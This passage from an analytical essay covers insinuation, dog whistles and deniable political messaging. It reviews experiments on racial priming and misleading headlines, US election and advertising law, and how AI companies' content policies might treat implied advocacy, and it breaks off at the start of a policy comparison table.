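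Hall and Mazzarella (2023), in *Pragmatic inference, levels of meaning and speaker accountability*, repeated the comparison with new stories and a preregistered plan. They recruited 278 people and kept 126 after a similar exclusion. Again, 74% trusted the speaker who implied the falsehood over the one who stated it in full. Their second study, which kept 169 of 320 people, gave the speakers a motive to deceive. It also included speakers who said part of the message and left the hearer to fill in the rest. For instance, "Marie is ready" is incomplete until the hearer supplies "for the interview". Participants preferred the speaker who implied the falsehood to one who used such an incomplete sentence, by 79% to 21%. Other speakers used a complete sentence that the hearer read something extra into, such as a causal link between two events joined by "and". Participants preferred the speaker who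 implied the falsehood to these speakers by only 54% to 46%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Hall and Mazzarella were surprised that, in a direct comparison, 79% of participants trusted a deceiver who stated the falsehood outright over one who used an incomplete sentence. They tentatively suggest that the incomplete sentence looked like a sly attempt to be able to deny the claim later. If so, an author who is too obviously trying to preserve deniability could lose more trust than one who simply lies.

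Hints don't always protect the speaker. *Commitment and communication* (Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues, 2020) studied broken promises. In one of its stories, Thomas invites James to a lunch and says that nobody may show up empty-handed. James replies, "Sure, I'll be there!" and brings nothing. Other participants read one of two versions in which James also says he will bring some food, and in one of these there is plenty of food anyway. Among 294 participants, willingness to rely on the speaker in future did not differ significantly between the implied and the explicit promise, but it was much higher when nobody had depended on the promise. People were slightly more inclined to say that the speaker had failed to live up to a promise if it was explicit. A third study, which used video clips and comic strips, gave less consistent results. Hall and Mazzarella report that in one of its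 two scenarios, participants thought an apology more necessary after an explicit promise than after an implied one.

These results are less contradictory than they look. Thomas had said exactly what he expected of his guests, so James's reply could hardly be understood any other way. A presentation at the central office is much weaker evidence that a projector has moved. An accusation against Vale also resembles a false report more than a broken promise, so the projector experiments are probably the better guide. But they make participants choose between two people, so they can't show how much trust the speaker who implied the falsehood lost overall. They also concern minor office mishaps, so they can't show whether voters would forgive a hint from their own side more readily than one from the other side.

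Unlike the experiments above, *Communication and deniability* (Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues, 2023) included a denial. In one of its stories, Thelma can't find Tommy, who later tells her that he "went to the laundry room". She then hears that he was with another student, Sara. In one version Thelma is Tommy's girlfriend, so he has a reason to mislead her, and in another she is his sister and has no objection to Sara. Half of the participants also read Tommy deny having said that he was doing his laundry and explain that he was helping Sara with the washing machine. Across 507 participants and four such stories, a motive to mislead multiplied the odds of a higher blame rating by about 1.9, while the denial made no significant difference.

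Their second experiment found that people were more willing than expected to reinterpret a remark when they learned that what they had inferred from it was false. That could help an insinuator. If an audit cleared Vale, some readers might decide that the writer of the contracts message had never accused anyone.

### Whether deniable messages escape enforcement

If hearers are this reluctant to pin an implied message on a speaker, enforcement may seem hopeless. The argument would go like this:

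1. A company can enforce a rule against a message only if it can attribute a prohibited meaning to it.
2. If another reading fits the words, the company can't attribute a meaning with enough confidence.
3. So deniable messages escape enforcement.

Premise 1 is false for rules about conduct. A network of fake accounts breaks a rule against fake accounts even if it posts only recipes.

Premise 2 is harder to dismiss. Camp quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who claimed in 2012 that a speaker can be held responsible for stating something but never for insinuating it. In Fricker's view, a charge of insinuation depends on the speaker's private intentions. Others may suspect that the speaker is lying about those intentions, but they can't prove it.

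Camp disagrees, arguing that insinuation makes it harder to hold speakers to account but doesn't give them immunity. On her test, a denial succeeds only if a hearer could reasonably have reached the speaker's alternative reading from the words, the conversation so far and some accessible set of assumptions. If every reasonable reading has the same objectionable content, the speaker is responsible for it. Otherwise, she wrote in *Sounds of Silence*, a 2017 post on the Blog of the APA, insinuation would amount to a "get out of jail free" card.

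A message can be deniable under one rule but not under another. The writer of the contracts message could claim to have been congratulating the brother on his success. That is conceivable but unconvincing, because "Funny how that works" makes little sense as congratulation. The writer could reasonably claim to have been criticising the tender rules, and that would be a defence under a ban on misleading information. But it would not help under OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messages if a rival campaign had ordered thousands of copies, because both readings would serve to turn voters against Vale.

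Context can also rule out readings that the words allow. Former FBI director James Comey told a Senate committee that Trump had said to him, about the investigation of Michael Flynn, "I hope you can see your way clear to letting this go". Senator James Risch objected that hoping is not ordering. Comey agreed about the words but said he took them as a direction, given the subject, his read of the president and the fact that they were alone. Camp adds that Trump had cleared the room first. Each of these facts makes an innocent context harder to construct, and American courts rely on similar facts to decide whether a veiled threat counts as a threat. For an AI company, the volunteer's instruction to "keep it deniable" would be the same kind of evidence.

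Repetition weakens a denial too. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an author means to accuse Vale, and that authors who do are three times as likely as those who don't to write a remark like the contracts message. One such remark raises the probability to 75%, and four raise it to almost 99%. The real figure for four would be lower because one person's remarks aren't independent evidence. Someone who honestly distrusts the city's tenders but doesn't mean to accuse Vale would also write about them more than once.

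The confidence a company needs depends on the action it is considering. Acting makes sense if the probability of a violation is greater than *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*), where *B* is the benefit of acting against a real violation and *C* is the harm of acting against an innocent user. Suppose declining to draft a violating text has a benefit of 2, and wrongly declining has a harm of 1 because the user can write the text without help. The company should then decline whenever it is more than 33% sure of a violation. Banning an account might have a benefit of 5 but a harm of 45 if the user is innocent, so the company would need to be more than 90% sure. A reviewer who is 70% sure that the contracts message is a violation could reasonably decline to write it but should not ban the volunteer.

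A threshold of 33% is defensible only if a wrongful refusal really does that little harm, since two out of three users right at the threshold would be innocent. The harm grows as more people depend on chatbots for their political writing. Peet's distinction between confidence and knowledge matters when a mistake would be more serious. A company might want something close to knowledge before publicly naming a campaign as the source of a smear, and premise 2 is fairly convincing in that case. It is also convincing when a company applies a rule against a specific false accusation to a single post, knows nothing about the author, and can only respond with a ban.

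## Dog whistles and the experiments on whether implied messages persuade

Most readers of the contracts message notice the hint, so its author needs a denial ready. A dog whistle, by contrast, is an expression that seems ordinary to most of its audience but carries an additional message, or triggers an attitude, for the rest. Suppose a leaflet says that Councillor Vale "answers to cosmopolitan donors". Many voters will picture rich people who travel a lot. But Soviet propagandists in the late 1940s used "rootless cosmopolitans" as a label for Jews, and antisemites, who still use the word that way, will take the leaflet to mean that Jewish money controls Vale.

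*Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024) lists examples that use numbers and pictures. Neo-Nazis write "88" for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, though an 88 on a sweatshirt may only be the wearer's graduation year. Austrian Nazis post photographs of egg dumplings, Hitler's favourite food, on his birthday, and one policeman received a prison sentence for doing so. Anti-vaccination groups use carrot, cake and pizza emojis in place of "vaccination" to get past content moderators.

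### Coded messages and unnoticed effects

Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, sorts dog whistles by whether the target audience notices them and whether the speaker intends them. An overt dog whistle sends a coded message that its targets recognise and outsiders miss. For example, in his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness of the American people. Most listeners heard ordinary speechwriting, but fundamentalist Christians knew the phrase from a hymn and associated it with the power of Christ.

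A covert dog whistle influences people who don't notice it. Saul's main example is a 1988 advertisement from George H. W. Bush's campaign against Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts. The ad told the story of William Horton, a Black prisoner who committed violent crimes while on leave under a state programme. It showed his photograph but never mentioned race. Saul thinks the ad led white viewers to draw on their racial attitudes when choosing a candidate, and that this worked only as long as they didn't realise they were doing it.

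| | The speaker intends it | The speaker doesn't intend it |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | Bush says "wonder-working power" to reach fundamentalists | A candidate condemns the Dred Scott decision without knowing that anti-abortion campaigners use it as a code |
| Covert | The Bush campaign makes the Horton ad | Reporters replay the ad in stories about crime or negative campaigning |

(In the Dred Scott decision of 1857, the US Supreme Court held that no Black person could be a citizen. Opponents of abortion often compare it to *Roe v. Wade*.)

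In the Horton case, reporters did most of the spreading of the implied message, since the original ad ran only briefly in a small area. A language model that has learned to pair "crime" with "inner city" could similarly spread an implied message by repeating the phrase in a draft speech. The phrase could have the effect of a dog whistle without anyone intending it.

Saul counts "inner city" as covert. "Cosmopolitan" could belong in any of the four cells. The leaflet's author may be addressing antisemites who know the code, or hoping to stir a vague dislike of outsiders that readers wouldn't connect with Jews. The author may also have meant only "rich". Saul's division therefore applies to uses of a word and not to the word itself, which makes a list of dog whistles hard to compile.

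### Inference from what hearers already believe

Khoo (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, argues that "code words are not code for anything". On this account, "inner city" just means a poor, crowded urban area, and hearers' own beliefs supply the rest:

1. A politician says that food stamps will mainly benefit inner-city Americans.
2. Some listeners already believe that most people in the inner city are poor African Americans.
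3. Those listeners conclude, perhaps without noticing, that food stamps will mainly benefit poor African Americans.

This can happen even if the politician has no idea who lives in the inner city. It also gives listeners deniability, since they can tell others and themselves that they object only to the cost. In 2014 Congressman Paul Ryan spoke of a "tailspin of culture" in the inner cities, where generations of men were not working. His colleague Barbara Lee said that "inner city" and "culture" were code words for "black". Ryan replied that he was talking about poverty and that his remark had "nothing to do with race". If Khoo is right, Ryan could have been sincere and Lee could still have been right about the effect of his words.

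One of Khoo's two main arguments against hidden meanings compares "inner city" with "funny", which can mean humorous or strange. "Smith is a funny man who is not humorous" makes sense because "funny" has both meanings. If "inner city" could likewise refer to either a place or a race, it would make sense to call Smith an "inner city pastor" even if he grew up in the suburbs and still lives and works there. But that sounds like a contradiction, so the phrase apparently can't mean a pastor who is poor and Black.

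The other argument is against the philosopher Jason Stanley, who thinks that such words carry a racial message in the background, much as "stop" carries a presupposition. It is self-contradictory to say "John stopped smoking. He never smoked at all." But a speaker can say without contradiction that food stamps help many inner-city families, "most of whom are white", even if the statement is false.

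These arguments are convincing for "inner city" but much less so for "88", because knowing facts about the number wouldn't lead anyone to Hitler. Khoo also allows the hearer's belief to be about the word itself, such as a belief that people who say "wonder-working power" tend to be Christians. That would cover "88" and "cosmopolitan" too, but if the speaker and hearer both believe that "88" stands for "Heil Hitler", this is hard to distinguish from the number having that meaning in their group.

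Khoo also considers a rival explanation, that the phrase "inner city" simply brings race to mind by association. If so, the phrase should also have an effect when a speaker merely quotes it, for example to complain that opponents "like to talk about the 'inner city' to scare voters". If people instead reason from their beliefs about a place, as Khoo proposes, then "densely populated, high crime, urban areas" might work as well as "inner city", although Khoo notes that people can hold a belief about a place under one description and not under another. Khoo doesn't think the evidence settles which explanation is right. A filter that looked for the phrase would miss the paraphrase and flag the complaint, and both would be mistakes if Khoo's theory is correct.

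### Signalling what kind of person is speaking

In *Signaling without Saying* (2024), the linguists Henderson and McCready treat dog whistles mainly as social meaning, the information about a speaker that hearers get from an accent or a choice of words. The speaker signals a persona, a recognisable type of person, to those who know the signal. The two linguists model this with game theory.

For example, suppose a quarter of politicians are fundamentalist Christians, who say "wonder-working power" in one speech out of ten, while other politicians say it in one out of 200. A listener who knows this and hears the phrase should raise the probability that the speaker is a fundamentalist from 25% to 87%. A listener who thinks all politicians use the phrase equally often should stay at 25%. Both listeners reason correctly from their different beliefs about who uses the phrase.

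This is probably the best account of the religious phrase. It also explains part of the effect of "cosmopolitan donors", which identifies the author to other antisemites. But the leaflet also seems to make a claim about Vale, which goes beyond the author's persona. The account fits "inner city" worst. In one experiment described below, interviewers read the phrase aloud in a telephone survey question, and it is hard to see what persona a survey question would signal. However, Henderson and McCready model two kinds of dog whistle meaning, so they aren't committed to explaining every case the same way.

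### Whether there is a message to recover

Some dog whistles are implicatures of the kind Grice described. When Bush said he opposed the Dred Scott decision, listeners could reason that everyone opposes it and that his remark had no bearing on the question, so he must have meant something else. Those who knew how anti-abortion campaigners used the case could work out what he meant. Saul thinks this derivation is at least plausible, and Camp treats the remark as a standard case of insinuation.

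"Wonder-working power" is less clear. Nothing in the sentence is irrelevant or odd, so an outsider has no reason to look for a further meaning, and even insiders disagree about what that meaning was. Saul suggests that Bush may have been attributing the power of Christ to the American people, or only showing that he was one of the faithful. When she presented this to American audiences, some Christians thought the first reading was exactly right, while others thought it would be heresy.

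Saul gives two reasons why a covert dog whistle doesn't seem to be an implicature. First, it conveys no particular claim, and only increases the influence of attitudes people already have. Second, it fails if the audience recognises what the speaker is trying to do, whereas hearers can only grasp an implicature by recognising what the speaker is getting at. Saul compares this to deception, which also depends on the victim not recognising the intention.

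This is a problem for the method of applying rules to the spelled-out message. A reviewer could write under the Horton ad, "If Dukakis wins, there will be more violent crime by Black men". Khoo describes the ad's apparent message in similar terms. But on Saul's view the campaign didn't want viewers to recognise any such claim, and viewers who did recognise it would have been harder to influence. A classifier that recovered every intended message perfectly would find none here. (Whether classifiers recognise the expressions themselves is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

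The speaker's intention is no easier to establish. Quaranto observes in *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* that critics of phrases such as "law and order" often infer from the phrase itself that the speaker means to send a racist message. An example in the Oxford University Press article shows how unsafe that inference can be. In 2012 the British politician Jeremy Corbyn tweeted support for an artist whose mural included hook-nosed bankers, a familiar antisemitic image. The article's author at first believed that Corbyn must have recognised the image, but became unsure after finding that many of her British friends did not.

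A company could instead ask what effect a text is likely to have, whatever its author intended. That is a question for experiments.

### What the early experiments found

The simplest result comes from experiments on religious appeals that Bethany Albertson published in 2015. Members of the speaker's religious group found both open and coded appeals persuasive. Outsiders found the open appeals unpersuasive, but they responded to the coded ones as they did to a message with no religious content. Coding an appeal therefore gave the speaker no advantage among insiders but avoided putting outsiders off, as the theory of the strategic speaker predicts.

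There is much more research on racial appeals, and most of it tests a theory from political scientist Tali Mendelberg's 2001 book *The Race Card*. Mendelberg starts from the fact that most white Americans came to reject open racism after the 1960s and don't want to think of themselves as racist. Yet many still hold views that psychologists call racial resentment, for example that Black Americans face little discrimination and have received more than they deserve. An explicit racial appeal puts these people on their guard, but an implicit one, such as a picture, can activate the resentment without their noticing.

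Researchers test this by measuring whether a message changes how well racial resentment predicts people's opinions, an effect they call racial priming. Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley (2005) surveyed 290 white adults by telephone, asking whether the government should spend money on new prisons to lock up "violent criminals" or on antipoverty programmes to prevent crime. Half of the participants heard "violent inner city criminals". According to Saul, racial attitudes were unrelated to answers to the first version, but when "inner city" was added, racial conservatives were more likely to choose prisons and racial liberals less likely.

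Priming of this kind need not change the total level of support, as an invented example shows.

| Wording | Racial conservatives who choose prisons | Racial liberals who choose prisons | Both groups, if equal in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| "violent criminals" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| "violent inner city criminals" | 65% | 35% | 50% |

The phrase "inner city" would have greatly changed what people's answers depended on without changing the result of a vote. A campaign would gain only if it reached mostly resentful voters, or if resentful voters reacted more strongly than others. Saul suggests that racial liberals may have recognised the phrase as a euphemism and reacted against it.

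Ismail White (2007) had participants read an invented news story about two congressmen debating welfare reform. Depending on the version, the Democrat defended food stamps as a safety net for many "African American", "inner city", "poor" or simply "American" families. Khoo reports that racial prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of white participants' opposition to food stamps only in the "inner city" version. In that version, the most racially resentful were less than half as supportive of more spending as the least resentful. The experiment had 181 white participants, or about 45 per version, so the estimate can't be very precise.

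The speaker who used the phrase was trying to win support for food stamps. A reviewer who asked what the message advocated would have correctly concluded that it favoured the programme. If White's result is right, the message still made prejudice a larger factor in readers' opposition.

Valentino, Hutchings and White (2002) varied the pictures in an ad for George W. Bush and kept the words the same. The narrator attacked wasteful government spending and an unfair system that gave health care to some while "others go without". One version showed neutral images such as medical files. Another showed a Black family receiving help as the narrator mentioned health care for some. A third added a white mother and child as the people who "go without". A control group watched a nonpolitical ad. Of the 346 participants, 293 were white.

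In the control group, racial resentment had no significant effect on which candidate people preferred. Among people who saw the Black family without the white one, Mendelberg's *Racial Priming Revived* (2008) puts the effect at 62 points, presumably the gap between the least and the most resentful viewers. Resentment also mattered more after the neutral version than in the control group, and Saul reports that its effect was as strong as after the version that contrasted Black and white families. She concludes that "government spending" has itself become a covert dog whistle.

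That conclusion is stronger than the design supports, because the control group saw no political ad. The neutral version may have made resentment matter just by reminding people of the differences between the parties. If Saul is right, though, any rule would face a serious problem, because no company could treat "government spending" as a suspicious phrase. She recommends adding content rather than removing it. When the researchers showed Black people in positive roles, such as a smiling veteran or a family, while the narrator praised hard work, the link between racial attitudes and the vote disappeared.

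Mendelberg's evidence for the theory includes an experiment in which 251 white residents of two Michigan towns watched news reports about a campaign. Resentment was clearly related to their policy preferences after an implicit racial appeal and unrelated after an explicit one. She also analysed interviews with 900 white Americans during the 1988 campaign. As exposure to the Horton story rose, resentful voters became more likely to favour Bush, and the pattern weakened after the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the Horton ad racist. But she estimated exposure from the date of each interview, so anything else that changed during the campaign could have contributed. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the interviews.

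### The failed replication and what followed

In 2006 Gregory Huber and John Lapinski published a study of racial messages that was by far the largest at the time and used a nationally representative sample. As Mendelberg describes it, they found that people rejected explicit appeals, and that implicit appeals were no better than explicit ones at priming resentment. Neither kind of appeal had a statistically significant effect compared with a non-racial message. Huber and Lapinski suggested that Mendelberg's samples had been too small and too local.

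Mendelberg's reply lists 17 studies in which racial cues did affect public opinion. Together they had more than 5,000 participants. She also identifies three weaknesses in Huber and Lapinski's study:

- Participants saw little difference between the supposedly implicit and explicit messages.
- Many, perhaps most, may never have seen the ad at all, because the system for showing it on their televisions often failed.
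- The researchers measured racial attitudes just before showing the ad, which could have primed everyone, including the people who then saw a non-racial message.

The second is the most serious if true, because an ad can't influence people who haven't watched it. The third is weaker than it looks because, according to Saul's and Khoo's descriptions, Hurwitz and Peffley, and separately White, also asked about racial attitudes first and still found an effect, although more time or questions may have come in between.

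Mendelberg's list of 17 studies includes only those that found an effect, so it can't show how many others found none. One study of television crime reports supplied 2,331 of the participants. In 12 of the 17, the racial cue was an image, usually of a suspect or someone on welfare. There is less evidence that wording alone has the same effect, and a text classifier can only analyze wording.

More recent experiments have mostly gone against the idea that implicit appeals have a special advantage. In *The Changing Norms of Racial Political Rhetoric* (2018), Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek ran four nationally representative survey experiments. Racial attitudes strongly and consistently influenced opinions whether the message was explicit or implicit. Many participants recognised racially hostile content, but it no longer angered or disturbed them. The result is striking because Valentino's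 2002 experiment was among the best evidence for the original theory.

Reny, Valenzuela and Collingwood (2020) tested appeals against immigrants and Latinos in two experiments, one before Donald Trump's rise and one after his election. Mendelberg's model failed in both, so Trump's presidency can't fully explain the failure. A conference paper from August 2026, *The "Racist Card"*, also reports that recent tests of the model have failed. It proposes that accusations of racism have lost their political power, while other researchers blame the decline of egalitarian norms. If the paper is right, responses like Jackson's, which seemed to work in 1988, may no longer have much effect.

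Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer reached a different conclusion in 2019 from two experiments on white Americans' views of welfare and gun control. According to Brown University (2019), the results supported the older theory that implicit appeals increase the influence of racial resentment and explicit ones do not. Wetts wrote in Talking Points Memo that implicit appeals were most effective at shifting opinion against welfare among white liberals with higher than average racial resentment. Perhaps resentful conservatives already opposed welfare too firmly for a message to move them much further.

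Racial cues probably do make racial attitudes count for more in people's political judgments, but it is doubtful that implicit cues still work better than explicit ones. Either way, a company that prohibited only explicit racial appeals would miss effective implicit ones. These would be more effective than the prohibited appeals under the original theory, and about as effective if the newer results are right.

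It is harder to say how much harm this does, because priming doesn't necessarily give anyone a false belief. The political theorists Robert Goodin and Michael Saward argue that a party can't claim a mandate for a policy that it only dog-whistled to some of its voters. Saul replies that this doesn't go far enough, because single-issue voters may have chosen the party for what it led them to believe about that policy. Covert dog whistles raise a different worry, that people vote for reasons they would reject if they became aware of them. But Saul points out that the music in a campaign ad or a candidate's looks can influence voters in the same way, so if this were enough to undermine a mandate, no government would have one.

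### The effect of true but misleading headlines

The clearest attempt to compare the harm from false claims with the harm from true but suggestive ones is a study of vaccine headlines that Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 stories about COVID-19 vaccines and measured how each affected people's intention to get vaccinated. A headline's effect was predicted by how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. They then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effects of all 13,206 vaccine links widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021.

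Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more persuasive per view than unflagged posts. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, false claims about the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points. But flagged links received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. Allen and colleagues estimated that, across Facebook's 233 million US users, flagged content lowered intentions by 0.05 points per user, while unflagged content that made people sceptical of the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

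Flagged links had 8.7 million views among 233 million users, or about 0.037 views per user. Multiplying by 1.5 points gives 0.056, close to the smaller published estimate. The same arithmetic shows that reach accounts for the entire 46-fold difference. If views of unflagged links were as persuasive as views of flagged ones, the difference would require 46 times as many views, or about 400 million. If they were half as persuasive, it would require about 800 million. CIDRAP puts the actual number in the hundreds of millions.

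A *Chicago Tribune* headline with 54.9 million views reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that the CDC, the US public health agency, was looking into the cause. Like the sentence that puts Vale joining the procurement committee before the brother's contracts, it states true things in an order that suggests one caused the other. According to the article, the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media don't click through. Even if each view was only half as persuasive as a view of a flagged post, the headline would have reduced vaccination intentions about three times as much as all the flagged posts combined.

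The estimate depends on several assumptions. Allen and colleagues extrapolated from 130 headlines to about a hundred times as many links, and they weighted each link's effect by its views, although someone's tenth alarming headline may matter less than the first. They measured intentions to vaccinate, not vaccinations. Their estimate that up to 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated without the sceptical content comes from an exploratory analysis. Flagging may also have limited the false posts' reach. If so, part of the 46-fold gap reflects successful enforcement, and it would be a mistake to conclude that companies should worry less about false claims.

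The figure also covers everything that fact-checkers left unflagged, including sound reporting that happened to worry people, so it doesn't measure implied content specifically. Whether the ratio would be similar in an election is even less certain. Public health officials want people to get vaccinated, but elections have no equivalent outcome, and journalists may be doing their job when a true story turns voters against a candidate.

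The study shows that a moderator who checks only for false claims can miss most of the influence of misleading content, even while catching the posts that are most harmful per view. Allen suggests prioritizing the accounts with the largest audiences. A social network can do that, but an AI company usually doesn't know how many people will see a post it helps draft. The company would also have to be willing to refuse a newspaper editor who asked for a literally accurate headline about a doctor's death.

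## How rules are worded to reach implied advocacy

A rule can catch an implied message only if its wording covers what the message implies. American judges have worked on this problem since the 1970s because election law has to separate campaign ads from other ads that mention politicians, and many campaign ads never mention voting. Their tests differ mainly in whether an ad that can be read more than one way counts as a campaign ad. AI companies' policies don't specify how to treat messages with more than one reading.

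### Looking for express words

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court considered a law that limited spending "relative to a clearly identified candidate". The justices found "relative to" too vague. As the US Supreme Court (2003) recounted in *McConnell v. FEC*, they therefore applied the limit only to ads with explicit words of advocacy, such as "vote for", "elect", "support", "defeat" and "reject". Lawyers came to call these terms "magic words". The justices still struck down the limit, partly because advertisers could so easily get around it.

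The contracts message contains no magic words, so under this test it isn't express advocacy, even on the eve of an election.

In *McConnell*, the Court gave an example of an ad that escapes the test. A group called Citizens for Reform sponsored it in Montana in 1996, when Bill Yellowtail was running for Congress. The group accused Yellowtail of preaching family values although he "took a swing at his wife", and of talking about law and order although he was a convicted felon. It added that he had failed to make his child support payments and then voted against child support enforcement. The ad ended, "Call Bill Yellowtail. Tell him to support family values."

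A program that searched for the magic words would flag this ad, which contains "support" three times and "voted against" once. But the support is for children and family values, and Yellowtail himself cast the vote. Nobody in the ad asks viewers to vote for or against him. The program would flag the ad correctly but for the wrong reason, and it would also flag a government notice about child support.

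All three judges who examined the evidence in the lower court agreed that the magic words requirement was "functionally meaningless". Advertisers could easily avoid the words and seldom wanted to use them. Douglas Bailey, a political consultant, testified that the most effective advertising "leads the viewer to his or her own conclusion", which is almost exactly what the volunteer asked the chatbot for.

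The best evidence comes from ads that candidates paid for, because candidates had no legal reason to avoid magic words. The Brennan Center for Justice studied television ads from the 2000 elections and found magic words in about one in ten of the candidates' ads. If all the candidates' ads were campaigning, the magic-words test had a recall of about 10%.

Congress had replaced the test in 2002 with a definition that required no interpretation. An "electioneering communication" was a broadcast that clearly identified a candidate for federal office, aired shortly before an election and targeted an audience of at least 50,000. Corporations and unions could not pay for such ads from their general funds, and anyone who spent more than $10,000 a year on them had to disclose the spending. In *McConnell* the Court upheld the definition because its parts were "easily understood and objectively determinable".

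The Yellowtail ad would meet this definition if it aired on a large enough station in October. The contracts message would not, because Vale is a local candidate and the message is a post. If Vale were running for Congress and an announcer read the same two sentences on television, the law would apply however people interpreted them. It would also apply to an ad asking viewers to call Vale about a dangerous bridge.

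### Asking whether another reading is reasonable

A case about ads of that second kind soon reached the US Supreme Court. In 2004 the anti-abortion group Wisconsin Right to Life wanted to broadcast ads that criticized senators for using filibusters to block votes on judges and asked people to contact Wisconsin's two senators, Russ Feingold and Herb Kohl. Feingold was up for re-election, so the 2002 law barred the group from using its general funds to run the ads close to the election. In *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007), the Court sided with the group by five votes to four. According to Whitaker, an attorney at the Congressional Research Service, the ruling limited the law without expressly overruling *McConnell*.

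Under the test in Chief Justice John Roberts's controlling opinion, the law may treat an ad like express advocacy only when it is "susceptible of no reasonable interpretation" except as a call to elect or defeat a particular candidate. The government has the burden of proof, and in a close case "the tie goes to the speaker, not the censor". Judges must stay within the "four corners" of the ad and can't rely on the speaker's intent or the likely effect on the election, according to PastPaperHero's *FEC v. Wis. Right to Life, Inc*, a summary for law students.

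The contracts message passes easily because it can reasonably be read as a call to look into the city's tenders. The Yellowtail ad is harder to judge because its last two sentences urge viewers to lobby the politician it names, as the Wisconsin ads did. But Roberts also relied on the fact that the Wisconsin ads didn't mention an election, a party or an opponent, and didn't comment on anyone's character or fitness for office. The Yellowtail ad is almost entirely about his character and mentions no bill he could support. A court would probably find that it had no reasonable reading except as an appeal to vote against him.

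Those last two sentences still help the sponsor defend the ad under the Roberts test, which gives advertisers a reason to add a phone number. In a brief for the *McConnell* case, the League of Women Voters quoted another ad from 1996, about the Arkansas Senate candidate Winston Bryant. It ended, "Winston Bryant: government waste, political junkets, soft on crime." The quoted text contains no request to call anyone, so a defender would have to present it as criticism of Bryant's record as attorney general.

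The justices disagreed about what a reasonable reader knows. Justice David Souter, in dissent, pointed out that Wisconsin voters who followed the news knew that Feingold backed the filibusters and that the group opposed his re-election for that reason, so to them the ad was plainly about the election. Roberts wanted judges to consider only basic background, so that a case about a short ad would not turn into a long inquiry into its context. Most particularized implicatures depend on the kind of context he wanted to exclude. Justice Antonin Scalia, who voted with Roberts on the result, thought that even Roberts's test was too vague and that only the magic words would be clear enough.

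A company that adopted the four corners rule would ignore its best evidence, because the volunteer's instruction to "keep it deniable" and the other 399 variants are outside the post. Roberts had good reasons to exclude intent in court. If intent counted, two groups could run the same ad and only one would face criminal penalties, and any group might have to go through a trial to prove what it had meant. Those reasons are weaker when the user has already typed the intention into the request and the penalty is a chatbot's refusal.

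In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court struck down the entire ban on corporate spending but upheld the disclosure rules, even for ads that were not equivalent to express advocacy. American law thus accepts broader wording in rules that require disclosure than in rules that ban spending.

### Judging the impression an ad leaves

US advertising law resolves doubts the other way, against the advertiser. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) treats an ad as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, about something that matters to their choices. The FTC looks at the net impression of the whole ad, so an ad can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is literally true. If reasonable consumers take an ad in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if it misleads only a significant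 minority.

*Kraft v. FTC* (1992) concerned ads saying that each Kraft cheese slice was made with five ounces of milk. This was true, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium, and the ads emphasised calcium for growing children. The FTC found that the ads implied a slice contained as much calcium as five ounces of milk. Kraft argued that the FTC needed a consumer survey to show that the ads made this claim, because advertisers can't predict which implied claims an official will see. The appeals court held that the FTC could rely on its own reading when an implied claim was reasonably clear from the ad.

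For less obvious claims, the Commission can test the ad on consumers. Researchers could test the contracts message the same way, by showing it to 200 voters and showing another 200 only the first sentence, "Vale's brother won three city contracts this year." They would ask both groups an open question about what, if anything, the message suggested about how the brother got the contracts. If 60% of the first group and 25% of the second mentioned help from Vale, the remark "Funny how that works" would account for the 35-point difference.

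It would be hard to apply a rule about significant minorities to the 25%, because those readers drew their inference from only a true sentence that any local reporter might print. The survey can't settle whether the reporter is responsible for that inference or only for what the wording adds to the bare fact, so a company would have to decide.

The FTC's approach doesn't legally apply to political ads, and it would fit some of them badly. A deception rule needs an implied statement that could be false. "Vale steered the contracts" is one, so a message that implies it is deceptive if the claim is false and enough readers take it from the message. The Yellowtail ad mainly implies "vote against him", which is neither true nor false, so if its facts are right, there is almost nothing in it to test under a deception rule. The magic words have the opposite limitation, since they are meant to identify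 campaigning, not false claims.

The FTC's test for targeted ads would be useful for judging dog whistles. When a seller aims an ad at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the Commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would interpret it. Under the same test, a reviewer would judge the phrase "cosmopolitan donors" by what antisemites would understand it to mean, provided there was evidence that the author was addressing them.

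European Union law defines political advertising by both purpose and authorship. Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025, covers paid messages, in-house messages and those that form part of a political advertising campaign. A message of this kind is political advertising if it comes from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, and isn't purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else counts if it is "liable and designed" to influence an election, voting behaviour or legislation. Officials consider the message's content, sponsor, language, aim, timing and other context, and how it spreads.

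A rival campaign's contracts message would therefore count because of who sent it, and no one would need to interpret it, but the volunteer's unpaid post of a personal opinion would not count. The Yellowtail ad would count even though Citizens for Reform was not a party, because it is hard to see what else the sponsor was paying for. The main consequences are a label, a notice saying who paid, and limits on using personal data to target the ad. As with the American disclosure rules, the wording is broad and the consequences are fairly mild.

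### What the AI companies' policies cover

The First Amendment restricts only governments, so AI companies are free to write their own rules. The table shows how the rules of three companies, including four successive approaches by Anthropic, apply to one post about contracts, the same message sent as 5,000 texts, and the Yellowtail ad. This assumes the stated facts are true and the senders don't hide who they are.

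| Policy | One contracts post | 5,000 texts | Yellowtail ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Unclear | Banned | Unclear |
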